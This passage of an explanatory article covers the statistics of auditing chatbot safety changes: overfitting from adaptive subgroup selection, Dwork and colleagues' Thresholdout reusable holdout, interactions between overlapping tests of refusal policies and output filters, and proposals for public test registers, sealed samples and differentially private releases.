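4. B measures the effect in this group on the same estimation sample. The estimate averages 1.5 points of harm, with a standard error of 0.6, so a typical 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 2.7.

B finds a significant harm about four times out of five, although the policy harmed nobody. This happens because B chose the group from A's estimates, so its members are no longer a random sample of the users who fit its description, even though B never saw any individual user's data and ran only one test. The problem gets worse if another auditor, C, divides B's group further.

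Correcting for two audits would not help, because a valid Bonferroni correction would have to count every group that A's report could have led B to test. Twenty subgroups can each show harm or benefit, so there are 2^20 such groups, more than a million, and the threshold for B's single test falls to about 0.00000005. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the general rule. If earlier results fit into k bits of information, they can lead to at most 2^k different next steps, so the chance of an error grows by a factor of at most 2^k. The estimation sample is therefore safer for the next auditor when earlier audits reveal less about it.

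In an experiment that shows the danger, the same researchers generated 10,000 random characteristics for 20,000 imaginary people and gave each person a random label, so nothing could predict the label better than a coin flip. They divided the people into a training set and a holdout set, and kept the characteristics that seemed related to the label in both. A model that combined 500 of these was right for over 63% of the people in the holdout set, though it would be right for only 50% of new people. Checking each characteristic against the holdout set had fitted the model to that set.

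### A reusable estimation sample

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the auditors and the sealed data. In the terms used here, it works like this:

1. An auditor explores the partition sample freely and submits a question whose answer is an average, such as the share of users in some group who had a harmful conversation.
2. The algorithm calculates the answer in both samples.
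3. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, with a little random noise added, it returns the answer from the partition sample. The auditor learns only that the samples roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the answer from the estimation sample with noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise hides the influence of any one user, so the next question can't depend much on which users were in the sealed sample. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the model from overfitting to the holdout set. When the researchers made 20 characteristics predictive, the analyst could still find a good model.

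The number of questions this method can answer grows exponentially with the size of the sealed sample, provided few of them use any of the budget. Answering arbitrary questions directly from sealed data takes more users. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) gives an efficient method in which the required sample grows with the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions need about twice as many users. The paper reports that this growth rate is nearly the best possible.

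The guarantee requires a very large sample. Suppose auditors want to ask 100 questions and get answers accurate to one percentage point with 95% confidence, with a budget of ten disagreements. The theorem's constants then require about 1.4 billion users, while a standard bound for 100 questions fixed in advance requires about 41,000. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for direct use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 people in the sealed sample and a threshold of four percentage points.

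A threshold of four points is too coarse for most subgroup effects in a chatbot test. In the partition sample, the top estimate among 20 unaffected subgroups averages 3.5 points, which is below the threshold, so the algorithm would confirm a nonexistent harm more often than not. With a threshold of one point, sampling error would make estimates from the two halves disagree about a subgroup roughly 70% of the time, even if nobody had selected it for its results. A budget of ten disagreements would then run out after about 14 questions. The reusable holdout therefore suits questions about a very large user base better than questions about small leaves.

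Auditors can protect a smaller sample by submitting all their frozen groups before anyone opens it. Twelve auditors could submit 96 groups in total by an agreed date and get all the results on the same day. Nobody's results can influence anyone else's groups, and every audit uses all 20,000 users. The results still need a correction for 96 tests, and follow-up questions need another test on new users, which the provider can run. Splitting the 20,000 users evenly among the 12 audits would also keep the audits separate, but it would make every standard error about 3.5 times as large.

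### Changes that run at the same time

Providers often test several changes at once, so a user may be on the new version in one test and the old version in another. Random assignment still makes each comparison fair, but the effect that a test measures is an average over the other changes. If a share q of users has a second change, the measured effect of the first is

(1 − q) × (effect without the second change) + q × (effect with it).

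Suppose a provider tests a new refusal policy and a new output filter at the same time, and both stop many of the same harmful conversations.

| | Filter off | Filter on | Effect of the filter (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old refusal policy | 10% harmful | 5% harmful | −5 |
| New refusal policy | 6% harmful | 4.5% harmful | −1.5 |
| **Effect of the new policy (points)** | **−4** | **−0.5** | |

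The new policy lowers the harm rate by 4 points without the filter and by 0.5 points with it. If half the users in the test have the filter, the measured reduction is 2.25 points, which is wrong for a launch either with or without the filter. If only 10% have it, the measured reduction is 3.65 points. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026) gives this mismatch with any real launch as a reason to analyse overlapping tests together.

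A second test can also create a false difference between groups. If the filter works only in English and half the users have it, the test of the new policy will show a benefit of 2.25 points for English speakers and 4 points for Portuguese speakers. Both random halves of the data will show the same difference. An auditor who doesn't know about the filter might conclude that the new policy suits Portuguese speakers better, although it would help both groups equally if the provider launched it without the filter.

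The best evidence suggests that such interactions are rare. Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* (2023) covered four large products, each with hundreds of tests a day on millions of users. For every pair of tests running on one day, it tested whether the effect of one depended on which version of the other a user saw. This gave hundreds of thousands of combinations of test pairs and metrics. Three products showed no interactions. The fourth showed them in about one combination in 50,000, and none had two significant effects in opposite directions.

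This is good evidence that strong interactions are rare in ordinary product tests, but weaker evidence about moderate ones. With 200,000 comparisons, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.00000025 to count as significant after the correction. Microsoft accepts that the analysis could have missed the difference between a 10% and an 11% effect, but argues that this rarely matters for a decision to launch. The company also warns that the results depend on the product. *Synthesizing Evidence* (2025) reports a counterexample from earlier research, which found interactions among three overlapping experiments on a short-video platform with hundreds of millions of daily users.

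Microsoft's result probably doesn't carry over to safety changes that act on the same refusals. Most pairs of product tests change unrelated things, such as the order of search results and the look of a page. Two safeguards against the same request are much more like Microsoft's example of a conflict, in which one test turns an advertisement's text red and another turns its background red. One safety change might make a chatbot answer messages about self-harm with a helpline number, while another blocks any answer that mentions suicide. Each could help by itself, but when both are active, the second might block the answer that contains the helpline number.

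A provider can look for this by comparing all four combinations. With 10,000 users in each, the estimated interaction has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the 3.5-point interaction in the table would be easy to detect. In a subgroup with 5% of the users, the standard error is about 2.7 points, so a test would usually miss an interaction of that size.

One safety change can also affect who encounters another. *interaction effects in online experimentation* (2023) calls this a traffic interaction, as opposed to a metric interaction, in which the combined effect differs from what the separate effects imply. Hosseini describes two overlapping notification tests at LinkedIn. Of the members given the old version in the first test, 96% never entered the second, compared with 79% of those given the new version. Hosseini's method groups users by which tests they entered and compares versions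 within each group. It fails in a case like this because the first test changes who is in each group.

Safeguards that can each block the same request would often have the same problem. If a new system prompt makes the model refuse a request, the model never writes the dangerous answer that the output filter would have blocked. Evaluators who study only users whose conversations reached the filter would be studying a group partly determined by the new prompt. They need to compare everyone assigned to each combination of changes, and any claim they publish needs to list the other changes running at the time. Outside auditors can't do this unless the provider tells them about its other tests.

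### Who could keep a register or a sealed sample?

With a public register of tests, readers could at least see how many results went unreported. Before opening the estimation data, each auditor would record the model version, the groups, the outcome, the planned test and any other changes running at the same time. The entry would stay public even if the audit found nothing. A reader who sees a report of one harmed group could then check whether it came from one test or from 96. A university, a standards body or a government institute could keep the register at little cost and without holding any user data.

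A sealed sample is harder to arrange. The provider could hold it, since it already has the data, but it can look at its own logs, and competing auditors may not trust it to run their tests fairly. A government institute or an independent trust could hold a copy and run the auditors' code, but it would need money, staff and legal access to conversations. If the institute also conducts audits, it shouldn't decide whose tests run first. A partial solution is to measure effects only in users who join after the auditors have registered their groups, so that nobody, including the provider, can choose groups based on the outcomes. This delays the results by weeks or months, during which the safety change may be harming people.

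Sharing one error budget also creates conflicts. Robertson and colleagues expect drug companies in a joint trial to resist a stricter threshold than their rivals face, and product teams to object when other teams' results determine theirs. Auditors would object for the same reasons. A shared budget is also open to abuse. A provider could use it up before a critic's turn by registering dozens of pointless tests, or a critic could register many obvious harms to gain extra budget, then test doubtful claims at lenient thresholds. Giving each auditor a separate budget prevents both tactics but brings back the 46% chance that at least one of 12 auditors makes a false claim.

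Secrecy is a more serious objection to registering in advance. If a public entry names Portuguese-speaking teenagers, the provider could improve the chatbot for that group before the audit, and rival auditors could study the same group. The entry could also reveal a weakness that people might exploit. The register could accept sealed entries and publish them with the results, or after a fixed period if no results appear. Providers would still have to disclose some of their unreleased changes to whoever runs the register.

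Chu and colleagues offer their labelled dataset to researchers on request, subject to ethics approval, but they don't release the raw transcripts because these contain intimate disclosures. Other auditors therefore can't easily check whether a different set of labels would give the same 12 differences.

A custodian could release only noisy results, using differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of a given result. Thresholdout also uses this technique, and *PAPRIKA* (2020) combines it with false discovery control over time. But the noise also hides small effects. Suppose the custodian publishes all 96 leaf estimates from 12 trees grown for the same 20,000 users, and adds enough noise that changing one user's outcome could change the probability of the published results by at most a factor of 2.7. With 1,250 users on each policy in a leaf,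 the standard method adds noise of about 1.4 points to each estimate, slightly more than its sampling error of 1.2 points. The smallest harm that a single uncorrected test could detect with 80% power would rise from 3.4 to about 5 points.
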